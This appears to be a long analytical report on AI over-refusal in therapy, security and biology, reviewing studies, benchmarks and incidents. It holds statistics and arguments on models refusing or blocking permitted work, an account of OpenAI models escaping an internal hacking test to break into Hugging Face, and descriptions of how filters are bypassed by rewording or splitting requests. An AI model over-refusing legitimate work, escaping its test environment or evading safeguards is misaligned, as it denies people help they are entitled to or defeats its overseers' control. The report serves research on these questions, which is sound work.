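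Survey participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64, on either side of the neutral midpoint of 4. Individual ratings varied so widely that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, participants rated the long-term effects (4.07) better than the short-term ones (3.49), which may mean they thought a refusal would be unpleasant at first but might do some good later. The long-term ratings are predictions, though, since the researchers didn't follow anyone over time.

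The descriptions came from news reports and Reddit discussions, where people mostly share bad experiences. Only 13 of the 32 users had themselves been refused while seeking support. The averages therefore can't show how harmful refusals usually are, but they were close to neutral even though most of the descriptions were complaints.

The interviews are more informative about why a refusal hurts. Tang and colleagues divide the experience into five phases. In the first, before any refusal, users form **expectations** from the media, friends and the chatbot's warmth. One user had come to see ChatGPT as a friend and was angry when it wouldn't discuss something. Another, who thought of it as a tool, still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help during an online argument. Professionals said they explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, and wanted chatbots to likewise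 explain their limits before users come to depend on them.

The second phase is the **encounter**, in which the system often misjudges what the user wants. When one man remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt watched and wondered what it would do with the information. Several users wanted the chatbot to check what they meant before refusing. A professional gave the example of someone who asks where to find methamphetamine. She understood why a chatbot would refuse, but she would ask what the person hoped to get from it, since they might have a landlord who accepts the drug instead of rent.

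Users found hard refusals shaming, but one woman had come to prefer them to soft refusals because she could at least tell that something she wrote had triggered the system. To her, a soft refusal was "camouflage" that made the rest of the reply harder to trust. She liked that Replika, a companion chatbot, says it is still learning to talk about a subject, which puts the blame on the software. The wording of a refusal matters most to people who already feel worthless. One professional warned that someone with depression would probably take a refusal to mean that even the AI didn't want to help.

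Professionals and users disagreed most about the fourth phase, the **referral**. Professionals generally favoured sending people to human care, because nobody can predict what a chatbot will write or how a person in crisis will read it, but one worried that giving only a crisis number could feel as if the AI were hanging up. Users' views depended largely on their access to care. A man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre later felt that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. A disabled woman feared that calling 988 could bring the police to her door, and suggestions such as taking a walk upset her because they ignored her disability.

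One professional suggested asking the user which of two services, such as a phone line or a text line, they would be more likely to use. Offering a choice makes the next step more concrete and takes little extra effort, but the study didn't test whether it leads more people to make contact.

The last phase is the **aftermath**. Some users came to accept the refusal. One understood that it was meant for safety but still felt that nobody could help. Another took the same problem to Gemini. Therapists also upset clients when they report a suicide risk, but they can meet the client again and try to repair the relationship. The professionals thought chatbots couldn't do this, and one suggested that a chatbot should at least ask later whether the user had called anyone.

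All this suggests that the effect of a refusal can depend on what came before it. Tang and colleagues argue that a refusal from a system that was open about its limits is a different outcome from the same refusal by a system that first encouraged intimacy. A benchmark that scores a single reply would give both the same score.

### How reassurance can defeat exposure therapy

In some treatments, a kind and cautious reply can be a mistake. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the therapist explains the method, then asks the patient to relive the traumatic memory aloud and stay with it while the distress rises. During this stage, called imaginal exposure, the therapist says little apart from encouraging the patient and asking how strong the distress is. They discuss the meaning of the event afterwards.

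People with the disorder tend to avoid reminders of the trauma, which brings relief but maintains the fear. Imaginal exposure lets them discover that they can bear the memory. If the therapist interrupts to say "you are safe" or asks the patient to focus on the room, the patient avoids the memory again and may conclude that they needed rescuing from it.

Reassurance can cause similar trouble outside formal therapy. An advocate who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder told Ajmani and colleagues that seeking reassurance is often part of the illness. A chatbot that provides it on demand can therefore strengthen the compulsion. A better reply might encourage the person to tolerate not knowing.

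Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested whether models interrupt exposure in this way. They took 250 moments from artificial therapy conversations covering 20 types of trauma and asked four models to reply as the therapist. Three other models judged each reply, using an answer from a model trained on the treatment protocol for comparison. The judges scored, among other things, whether the reply acknowledged the patient's distress, suited the therapy, and mentioned crisis services only when there was a reason to.

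The first two columns of the table give average scores, from 0 to 1, for the 175 scenes that an automated classifier labelled as close to a crisis. The last two columns cover all 250 scenes.

| Model | Acknowledged distress | Suited the therapy | Flags for needless crisis resources | Replies containing "you are safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2 | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 139 | 41.6% |
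| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 83 | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 50 | 1.6% |

Every reply from Gemini and Qwen in these scenes acknowledged the patient's distress, but many didn't suit the treatment, so a test that measured only empathy would have missed the problem.

Suhas and colleagues describe three patterns in the unsuitable replies, the most common of which was bringing the patient back to the present too early. In one scene, a patient relives a car crash, frozen in front of oncoming traffic. The comparison answer only asks for a distress rating, while Qwen tells the patient that they are safe in the room and guides them through a breathing exercise. Judges flagged this pattern 173 times for GPT-OSS-20B, 162 for Qwen and 139 for Gemini.

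A second pattern was mistaking a memory for a current emergency. When a patient recalled being held hostage, Gemini advised them to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. The researchers found 49 such cases for Gemini.

The third pattern was inserting crisis resources into the exercise, which judges flagged 274 times. Qwen, for example, urged a patient who was recalling a sexual assault to contact emergency services, as if the assault were still happening. The flags appear to be individual judges' verdicts, of which there were about 3,000 across the four models, so one reply may account for up to three flags. Even so, the gap between Sonnet's 2 flags and Gemini's 139 is too large for repeat counting to explain, and it suggests that a model can respond with care to a painful memory without giving a hotline number.

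Sonnet did less well in a second test, on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the models had to challenge a client's unhelpful thought and offer a more balanced one. All four models did well on 146 ordinary exercises. The researchers then added signs of greater distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 exercises. Judges detected safety additions in 31.0% of Sonnet's cases, up from 0.7%. Sonnet typically did the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. GPT-OSS-20B left more exercises unfinished, and its completion score fell from 92% to 71%. Gemini and Qwen performed almost as before and added no safety content.

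Suhas and colleagues count Sonnet's safety checks as interference, partly because the models were instructed not to insert crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. Counting them as interference is debatable, because many therapists would want to ask about thoughts of self-harm when a client mentions them. Research on asking about suicide suggests that the question would do little harm. A model that ignored the disclosure and completed the exercise scored better, but it may have missed the most important thing the client said.

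The two tests also make it harder to blame safety training in general, because Gemini inserted crisis resources most often during exposure and never in the second test, while Sonnet did nearly the reverse. The researchers didn't compare versions of the same model with and without safety training, so a lack of knowledge about exposure therapy may explain the models' mistakes instead. A clear instruction to follow the protocol might fix some of the errors.

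### What simulated therapy leaves open

The scores are uncertain because no human clinician graded the replies, and the judges often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the replies an average of 0.52 for how well they suited the therapy, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. Opus tended to mark replies down for interrupting the exposure, while GPT-5.4 seemed to grade them as ordinary supportive conversation. The judges' scores for false reassurance agreed no more than they would have by chance.

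Suhas and colleagues emphasise a collapse in performance in scenes labelled as imminent risk, but only six scenes had that label, and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet on them, 0.72 and 0.33. The hostage memory was one of the six, so the classifier, another language model, seems to have also mistaken a memory for present danger. If a patient were about to attempt suicide, a therapist might rightly stop the exposure, and a low score for departing from the protocol would be misleading.

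The experiment's main limitation is that an artificial patient can't recover, get worse or drop out of treatment. The experiment shows that some replies depart from the protocol. According to the theory behind the treatment, this should make it less effective, but measuring the effect would require real patients. Suhas and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety improved among 210 participants. The trial shows that such outcomes can be measured, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reassurance or referrals.

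Whether a crisis referral helps also depends on the setting. In prolonged exposure therapy, a therapist has assessed the patient beforehand and can respond if something goes wrong. Someone who relives an assault alone at home, with only a phone, may need the grounding exercise and crisis number that would disrupt a supervised session. If a user gives a general chatbot the same account without mentioning therapy, the chatbot can't tell whether the assault happened in the past or has just happened, so it should probably start by asking.

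## Penetration testing, malware analysis and incident response

People who defend computer systems use the same words as people who attack them. An analyst removing malware and a criminal writing it might both ask, "How does this program survive a restart?" The evidence only partly supports the usual explanation for over-refusal in security, which is that models treat attack vocabulary as a sign of malicious intent. Some models that refuse harmless work also help with tasks they should probably turn down.

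Three kinds of defensive work involve a lot of attack material. In penetration testing, an organisation permits someone to attack its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. Malware analysts take malicious software apart to learn what it does and how to detect it. Incident responders work out how an intruder broke in and what was stolen, and then shut the intruder out.

Malware analysts have to read malicious code to write rules that detect it, and incident responders often get their best evidence from logs of the intruder's commands. Penetration testing is the hardest case for an AI model because the tester, unlike a responder reading a log, does exactly what an attacker would do, but with permission.

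### Prompts from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) is the main study of over-refusal in this field. It examines how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 responded to 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend working computer systems against professional attackers. All three models date from 2024, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

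The models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%, counting soft refusals and answers too generic to use. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues compared prompts that contained any of 11 offensive terms, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", with those that didn't. They also compared prompts with and without authorisation claims, such as a student's statement that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders).

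| Prompts | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| With an offensive term | 30.5 |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2 |
| With an authorisation claim | 21.8 |
| Without an authorisation claim | 11.6 |
| With an offensive term and an authorisation claim | 50.0 |
| With an offensive term but no authorisation claim | 28.7 |
| System hardening (tightening settings to make a system safer) | 43.8 |
| Malware analysis | 34.3 |
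| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7 |
| Incident response | 18.9 |
| Log analysis | 0.0 |

Campbell and colleagues conclude that attack-related vocabulary is the main predictor of refusal, that claiming authorisation makes refusal more likely, and that models refuse most often where defenders most need help. Readers can check each conclusion against the published figures.

### How many refusals the vocabulary explains

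If *q* is the share of prompts that contained an offensive term, the two refusal rates have to average out to the overall rate:

30.5*q* + 11.2(1 − *q*) = 12.2

This gives a *q* of about 5%. With 291 refusals in total, the only whole numbers that reproduce both published rates are 36 refusals among 118 prompts with a term and 255 among 2,272 without one. The ratio of the two rates is 2.72, as published. A standard chi-squared test on these counts gives 37.2, against 37.3 in the paper, so the reconstruction is probably right.

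Most refusals had another cause, since 255 of the 291 (88%) were for prompts that contained none of the listed offensive terms. If the models had refused the 118 prompts with those terms at the same rate as the rest, they would still have refused about 13 of them. The terms could therefore explain about 23 extra refusals, or 8% of the total.

Even those 23 may not be due to the words. Campbell and colleagues call the requests they compared "semantically equivalent", but the students wrote the prompts for their own purposes, and nobody matched them in pairs. A prompt that contains "exploit" may also ask for something riskier. Uppaal and colleagues avoided this problem in OpenSafeIntent by writing several versions of each task.

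The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a term and an authorisation claim rests on even less evidence. If *n* of the 118 prompts also contained a claim, then

0.500*n* + 0.287(118 − *n*) = 36

and *n* is 10. The models refused five of these ten prompts and 31 of the other 108. One more refusal would have raised the rate to 60%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The figure can't show that a claim makes matters worse when a prompt already contains an offensive term.

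The evidence on authorisation claims in general is somewhat better, since roughly 6% of the prompts contained one. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim may alert the model to a sensitive request or resemble the false claims attackers make. To test whether the claims caused refusals, they took prompts that had been refused and had them rewritten without the claim. They report that the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But a model's response to the same prompt can vary, so if the researchers retried only the refused prompts, the rate was almost certain to fall even if removing the claim had no effect. Resubmitting those prompts unchanged would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

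The refusals also may not all have been mistakes. In the one refused prompt that the paper prints in full, a student asks Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team. The purpose may have been innocent, but the program is an attack tool, and Llama could not verify where the student would use it.

### Errors in counting refusals

Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching responses for set phrases. Some clearly indicate a refusal, such as "I can't help", but others, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", are common in ordinary security advice. A complete answer about securing a server might well recommend blocking potentially malicious traffic, and the search would count that answer as a refusal.

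This could explain the oddest result in the table. System hardening consists largely of changing settings and closing unused entry points. It has less to do with attacks than malware analysis does, yet its refusal rate is the highest. The detector may have made the same mistake that the paper attributes to the models. The category may also be tiny. Seven refusals in 16 prompts would produce 43.8%, and the paper doesn't give the number of prompts in each category.

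Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand to check the detector. The detector classed 50% of them as refusals, compared with 35% by majority vote of the researchers, and the two methods agreed on 80% of responses. These figures imply that the detector correctly identified 65 refusals, wrongly flagged 35 other responses and missed five refusals.

The published rates are not necessarily upper bounds, although Campbell and colleagues infer that they are. The detector flagged 12.2% of the full set, so a sample in which it flagged half can't be representative. If the researchers drew 100 flagged responses and 100 unflagged ones, the same error rates in the full set would produce about 102 false alarms and 105 missed refusals, which nearly cancel out. The overall rate of 12.2% could then be about right even though a third of the flags were wrong. Comparisons between tasks would be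 less reliable, because the false alarms are probably concentrated in subjects where a good answer discusses malicious activity.

The study also doesn't establish how much the refusals hurt the students. The paper mentions comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but doesn't give the result. Campbell and colleagues are more worried about automated defenders, because a person can try another tool, while a software agent may report the job as done when it has failed. Their experiment didn't include agents, and a developer can program an agent to pass a refused task to a person or a different model.

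### Why embeddings predicted refusals and keywords didn't

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. One used prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar content have similar numbers. Another used only whether the prompt contained an offensive term and whether it contained an authorisation claim.

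Each classifier's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The classifier using embeddings scored 0.827, and the one using the two keyword features scored 0.572.

The low keyword score is mostly a consequence of how rare the keywords were. An offensive term appeared in 36 of the 291 refused prompts (12.4%) and 82 of the 2,099 answered ones (3.9%). For a single yes-or-no feature like this,

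AUC = ½ + ½(0.124 − 0.039) ≈ 0.54

Adding the authorisation claims raises the score to about 0.56, close to the paper's. The classifier can rank the roughly 90% of prompts that have neither feature only at random, which pulls the score towards 0.5. A term could double or triple the chance of refusal in the prompts that contain it and still produce a score this low.

Campbell and colleagues take the embeddings' success as evidence that models react to a request's similarity in meaning to harmful content and don't simply match keywords. This is plausible, but embeddings reflect a prompt's vocabulary as well as its subject and the kind of help requested. If the models reacted to words outside the list of 11, such as "password" or "malware", embeddings could predict that too. A classifier that used every word in the prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

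The refused prompts clustered. On average, 32.7% of a refused prompt's ten nearest neighbours were also refused, compared with 12.3% for an answered prompt. But the models still answered about two-thirds of the prompts most similar to the ones they refused, so a student who met a refusal would have found it hard to predict the next one.

### The attack logs that commercial models wouldn't read

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

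Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the team first tried to analyse the log with commercial models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The company said these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the log and the stolen credentials in it never left Hugging Face. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

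This looks like a clear over-refusal. Whoever ran the attack already had the commands, so explaining them would have provided little uplift, and the defenders needed the explanation urgently. However, the disclosure does not estimate the time lost to the blocked requests or attribute any damage to them. Hugging Face also wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

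The disclosure didn't name the models. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the company's technical timeline of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". This wording suggests that they did some of the analysis. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, names the same two models.

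On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It then admitted Hugging Face to its verified access programme for defenders, although the models named as having refused the work were Anthropic's.

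Both sides of the argument over guardrails can therefore cite the incident. Forlini's earlier article, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Sacks wrote this before OpenAI disclosed that its own models, running with fewer limits than usual, had carried out the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that responders can't work with tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the complaint is about examining evidence, which a provider could allow without letting its models attack anyone.

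Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, wrote for the security training organisation SANS that teams should test a capable open-weight model before they need one. Lee wrote, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, also urges security teams to depend less on restricted commercial models. This is sound advice for a company with suitable hardware and staff, but a small firm may have neither.

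### Why Anthropic blocks requests it considers harmless

Anthropic had already explained its approach two weeks before the disclosure, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026). The company sets its safety classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls this a "safety margin". With this margin, someone who gets past the classifier is likely to reach only harmless material at the edge of the blocked area. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting that this would frustrate users in return for making the model's other abilities widely available.

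Anthropic had recently made the filter even stricter. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so Fable 5 added little capability. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and warned that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July. The new classifier may have blocked some of the log analysis, but it isn't clear from the published accounts which safeguard was responsible.

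Security professionals had complained about Fable 5's guardrails from the start. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes a letter from security leaders saying that the guardrails became a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reports one researcher's complaint that even a request for a code review triggered them. But another researcher, Suiche of the AI security startup Tolmo, argued that it is better to catch too many people at first and relax the guardrails later.

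By November some users still hadn't noticed much relaxation. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in their own product. It found a flaw that a one-line change would fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. This is one angry account, but the safeguard it describes stepped in at a particularly unhelpful point. Finding a flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders, while repairing it helps only defenders, so a filter that allows the search and blocks the repair is blocking the less risky step.

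### Judging a request by its technical content

A filter would make fewer mistakes of this kind if it considered what an answer would enable someone to do. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, February 2026) proposes this approach and argues that stated intent is unreliable because attackers can hide their real purpose. In one of the paper's tests, three leading models refused a request to collect password files from a company's cloud storage and delete the records of doing so, but complied when the same request had a different introduction.

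Their framework ignores the introduction and rates the request itself on five properties:

- **Offensive action contribution** is the share of an attack that the model would carry out by complying.
- **Offensive risk** is the harm that the attack could cause, including how far it could spread and how easily the victim could recover.
- **Technical complexity** is the level of expertise in the answer, from something a novice could do to the work of a specialist with ten years' experience.
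- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often defenders make such requests in normal work.

The danger of a single answer depends on how much it raises an attacker's chance of success and how much harm the attack would do. Contribution and complexity together give an estimate of that increase in the attacker's chance, which is close to uplift. But Linder and colleagues assess the benefit by adding it up over all the defenders who make similar requests, because they expect most of the harm to come from a few capable attackers and the benefits to come from many ordinary users.

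The framework separates requests by how much the model would contribute to an attack, whereas a topic rule would treat them all alike. Checking private code for syntax errors contributes nothing. Checking the same code for common security flaws contributes a little, because an attacker would still have to work out how to use them. Writing working attack code as well contributes meaningfully, and if the model also finds targets and runs the code against them, it does nearly all the work of the attack.

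A developer can turn the ratings into a policy. The paper's strictest example allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Hugging Face's log analysis might well pass even this test. Linder and colleagues rate a similar task, searching network logs for signs of intrusion, as having significant defensive benefit, and explaining a past attack does little to help anyone carry out a new one. The student's password-guessing program would probably fail, since it would carry out a real part of an attack.

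The proposal relies on people to assign the ratings, and even experts disagreed about how much skill one of the tasks required. The experts drew on their own careers to estimate how often defenders make a request, which Linder and colleagues acknowledge is highly subjective. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary by Irregular, the security company where most of the researchers work, calls the framework "a structured synthesis of expert judgment, rather than objective measurement" and warns that the strictest policy would block many useful defensive requests. Nobody has yet published a test of whether a model that follows the framework makes fewer mistakes.

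An attacker can also divide a harmful project into small requests that each receive a low rating, as happened in an espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025. Linder and colleagues accept that developers would need other controls to examine many requests together.

Ignoring stated intent also means ignoring a user who admits to a harmful plan. Penetration testers will always make the same requests as attackers, so a content-based rule has to allow both or refuse both unless verified access distinguishes them.

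### Refusing harmless tests and accepting real targets

Agents sometimes over-refuse, but they also carry out offensive tasks that they should probably refuse. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026, ICML) tested eight models as agents free to run commands, on tasks involving weaknesses in government, healthcare, power grid and transport websites.

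In one test, the researchers built dummy servers and made them appear under the addresses of real websites. Attacking these servers couldn't harm anyone, so the researchers counted a refusal as a mistake. In another, they passed copies of the real sites' pages through their own server and added weaknesses. In the last, the agents examined unaltered public websites and planned a security assessment but weren't allowed to attack. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model refused.

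| Model | Dummy server with a real address | Real site with added weaknesses | Planning against an unaltered real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 62 | 13 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100 | 21 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99 | 5 or less | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 5 or less | 0 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3 | 5 or less | 4 |

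Five of the eight models refused at least 85% of the harmless tasks in the first column, but six refused 5% or fewer of the tasks on real sites with added weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of the harmless tasks and none of the ones on real sites.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the wording of the tasks also differed between the tests. The high rates in the first column are also less worrying than they look, because a model given the address of a real hospital has good reason to believe that the target is a real hospital, and few defenders disguise a practice server this way. Jones and colleagues want agents to inspect the target before they decide, and to weigh what they find together with the user's request.

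The agents inspected the real sites in most cases, but this rarely changed what they did. In the middle test, a model examined the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 attempts. When the researchers separately showed Claude Opus 4.5 what it had first seen of the site and asked whether the site was real, it answered correctly 85% of the time, but it had refused none of the tasks. When asked afterwards why they had helped plan an assessment of a real site, the models cited a defensive purpose in 69% of their explanations, although the prompt hadn't mentioned one.

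Whether all this compliance was wrong depends on the researchers' proposed rule that agents always refuse offensive testing in the four sectors, always allow it on obvious practice targets, and judge everything else by context. A permanent ban would protect hospitals from AI-assisted attackers, but it would also stop hospitals' own security teams from using agents for tests they badly need. Planning an assessment of a public website is also much less dangerous than attacking it. The results are stronger evidence that the models didn't use what they had learned about the target than that they would have caused harm in every case.

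Jones and colleagues also calculated a utility score by multiplying a model's success rate on dummy servers with local addresses by the share of dummy-server tasks it accepted when the address looked real. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 74%, while four models that refused nearly everything scored 0%. The researchers attribute Gemini's lead to a general tendency to comply, which would make it equally useful to an attacker.

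A model can both refuse harmless requests and help with harmful ones because it reacts to a feature that is only loosely related to harm. Suppose certain wording appears in 30% of harmless security requests and 40% of harmful ones. A model that refuses whenever it sees this wording will refuse 30% of the harmless requests and still help with 60% of the harmful ones. Making it stricter about the same wording would block more attackers only by refusing more defenders too. Reducing both errors requires better information, such as who owns the target, what the finished code would do, or whether the user wants to analyze an attack or launch one.

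Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, tested one source of such information. They wrote roughly 2,200 requests that would have harmful results but didn't reveal a harmful purpose, and gave them to nine coding agents. A safeguard that checked each step of the work caught considerably more of the harmful tasks than a decision based on the prompt alone, though it still missed some. Having the model think through its planned actions and their consequences before acting produced part of this improvement. Since all the requests were harmful, the results don't show how often either method would stop an honest defender.

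## Chemistry and biology teaching and research

Household bleach reacts with ammonia, which some glass cleaners contain, to produce toxic gases called chloramines, so people should not mix the two. Chemistry teachers explain this to teenagers, and many bottles carry a warning. The explanation gives almost no help to someone who wants to cause harm, and someone who has never heard it could mix the two and end up in hospital.

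Harming many people with a chemical takes a different kind of knowledge. An attacker would have to obtain the ingredients, make a large quantity safely, keep it stable and get it to the victims. Help with any of these problems could provide real uplift. Similarly, in biology, explaining why last year's flu vaccine may not work this year is very different from helping someone alter a virus. A filter that reacts to the topic can't distinguish these requests, and the biology filter that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 worked roughly this way.

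### Why developers accept more false alarms

A biological weapon could kill thousands of people, and nobody could recall it after its release, whereas a wrong answer about a drug dose might kill one person. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic doesn't think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but says this "with some uncertainty".

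A hypothetical calculation shows how this fear can justify a very blunt filter. Suppose an assistant has a million users, one of whom wants to make a weapon that would kill 100,000 people. The filter stops that person but also blocks 200,000 harmless users, who lose five minutes each, or about eight years of full-time work in total. If the assistant's help would have raised the chance of a successful attack by one in 10,000, the filter saves ten lives on average, which is easily worth the lost time. If the help would have raised the chance by only one in ten million, the filter saves a hundredth of a life on average, which doesn't seem worth it. Nobody can measure this increase in risk well, and the calculation ignores any medical research that the filter delays.

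### What Anthropic's filter blocks

Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives two reasons for blocking more: well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research, and models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the way the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy assembles. Without any training for the task, Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

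Anthropic therefore had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer most chemistry and biology requests instead of Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, describes the launch filter as covering "almost all biology queries". The company expected many false alarms but preferred them to delaying the model by weeks or months to refine the filter.

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology requests triggered a switch to the older model about 85% less often. Fable 5 became available for interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. This was still the policy for life-science research when Fable 5.1 came out in September, according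 to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Vetted life scientists can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable* explains that the filter also checks files, search results and anything else the model reads. A student who attaches a paper about a toxin could therefore set it off even with a harmless question. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from the older model. Developers who connect their own software have to set up that switch themselves, and until they do, their users get only a refusal. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that the filter blocks before the model writes anything, including legitimate requests blocked by mistake. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive.

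### What counts as a false positive

The same help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. But Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request was outside the area it meant to restrict, and that area includes dual-use virology. A vaccine researcher could be blocked from using Fable for any of their work, and none of those blocks would count as false positives. Many of them could still be mistakes under this report's definition of over-refusal.

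The company's overall figures are also hard to apply to scientists. At launch, Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's filters together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that is an average over all users. The August announcement reports the 85% reduction but doesn't give the false-positive rate before or after the change. The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 reports reassuring results on over-refusal in general, but Anthropic ran that test on Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards. The result suggests that the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it doesn't show how often the biology filter blocks them.

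### Exam questions that Fable 5 refused

Outsiders have measured the launch filter more directly. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Fable 5 and three other models several sets of existing test questions before the August update. These are the percentages that three of the models refused on the text-only sets:

| Question set | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 |
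|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exams) | 17.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Step 1 of the medical licensing exams covers the basic science that students learn before they treat patients. Step 1 questions made up 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals on MedQA and 45.1% of the questions it answered, which implies that it refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. The filter was therefore much more likely to block questions about the physiology and pharmacology that students learn than questions about the treatments that doctors choose.

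Most of the refused questions weren't especially difficult. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models. When Fable 5 answered, its accuracy was 96.6%, at least as good as theirs. Its raw score of 79.7% is misleading because it counts refusals as wrong answers, which makes the newer model look as if it knows less medicine than the others.

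On RareBench, a model receives a list of a patient's symptoms and suggests ten possible diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues then resubmitted the refused cases with a plainer prompt that no longer described the model as a clinical decision support system, and Fable 5 answered 104. They conclude that rewording doesn't help much and that the type of disease matters more.

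The paper's figures by type of disease suggest a slightly different conclusion, that rewording the prompt helped about half the time for some patients and almost never for others. The paper labels these figures as refusal rates under the original prompt, but they probably belong to the plainer one, because they add up to exactly its total of 1,011 refusals. Fable 5 refused nearly every case under the original prompt. The plainer wording got answers in only two of 624 cases in a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders. In another collection, where most of the answered cases were autoimmune diseases in adults, it got answers in 42 of 82.

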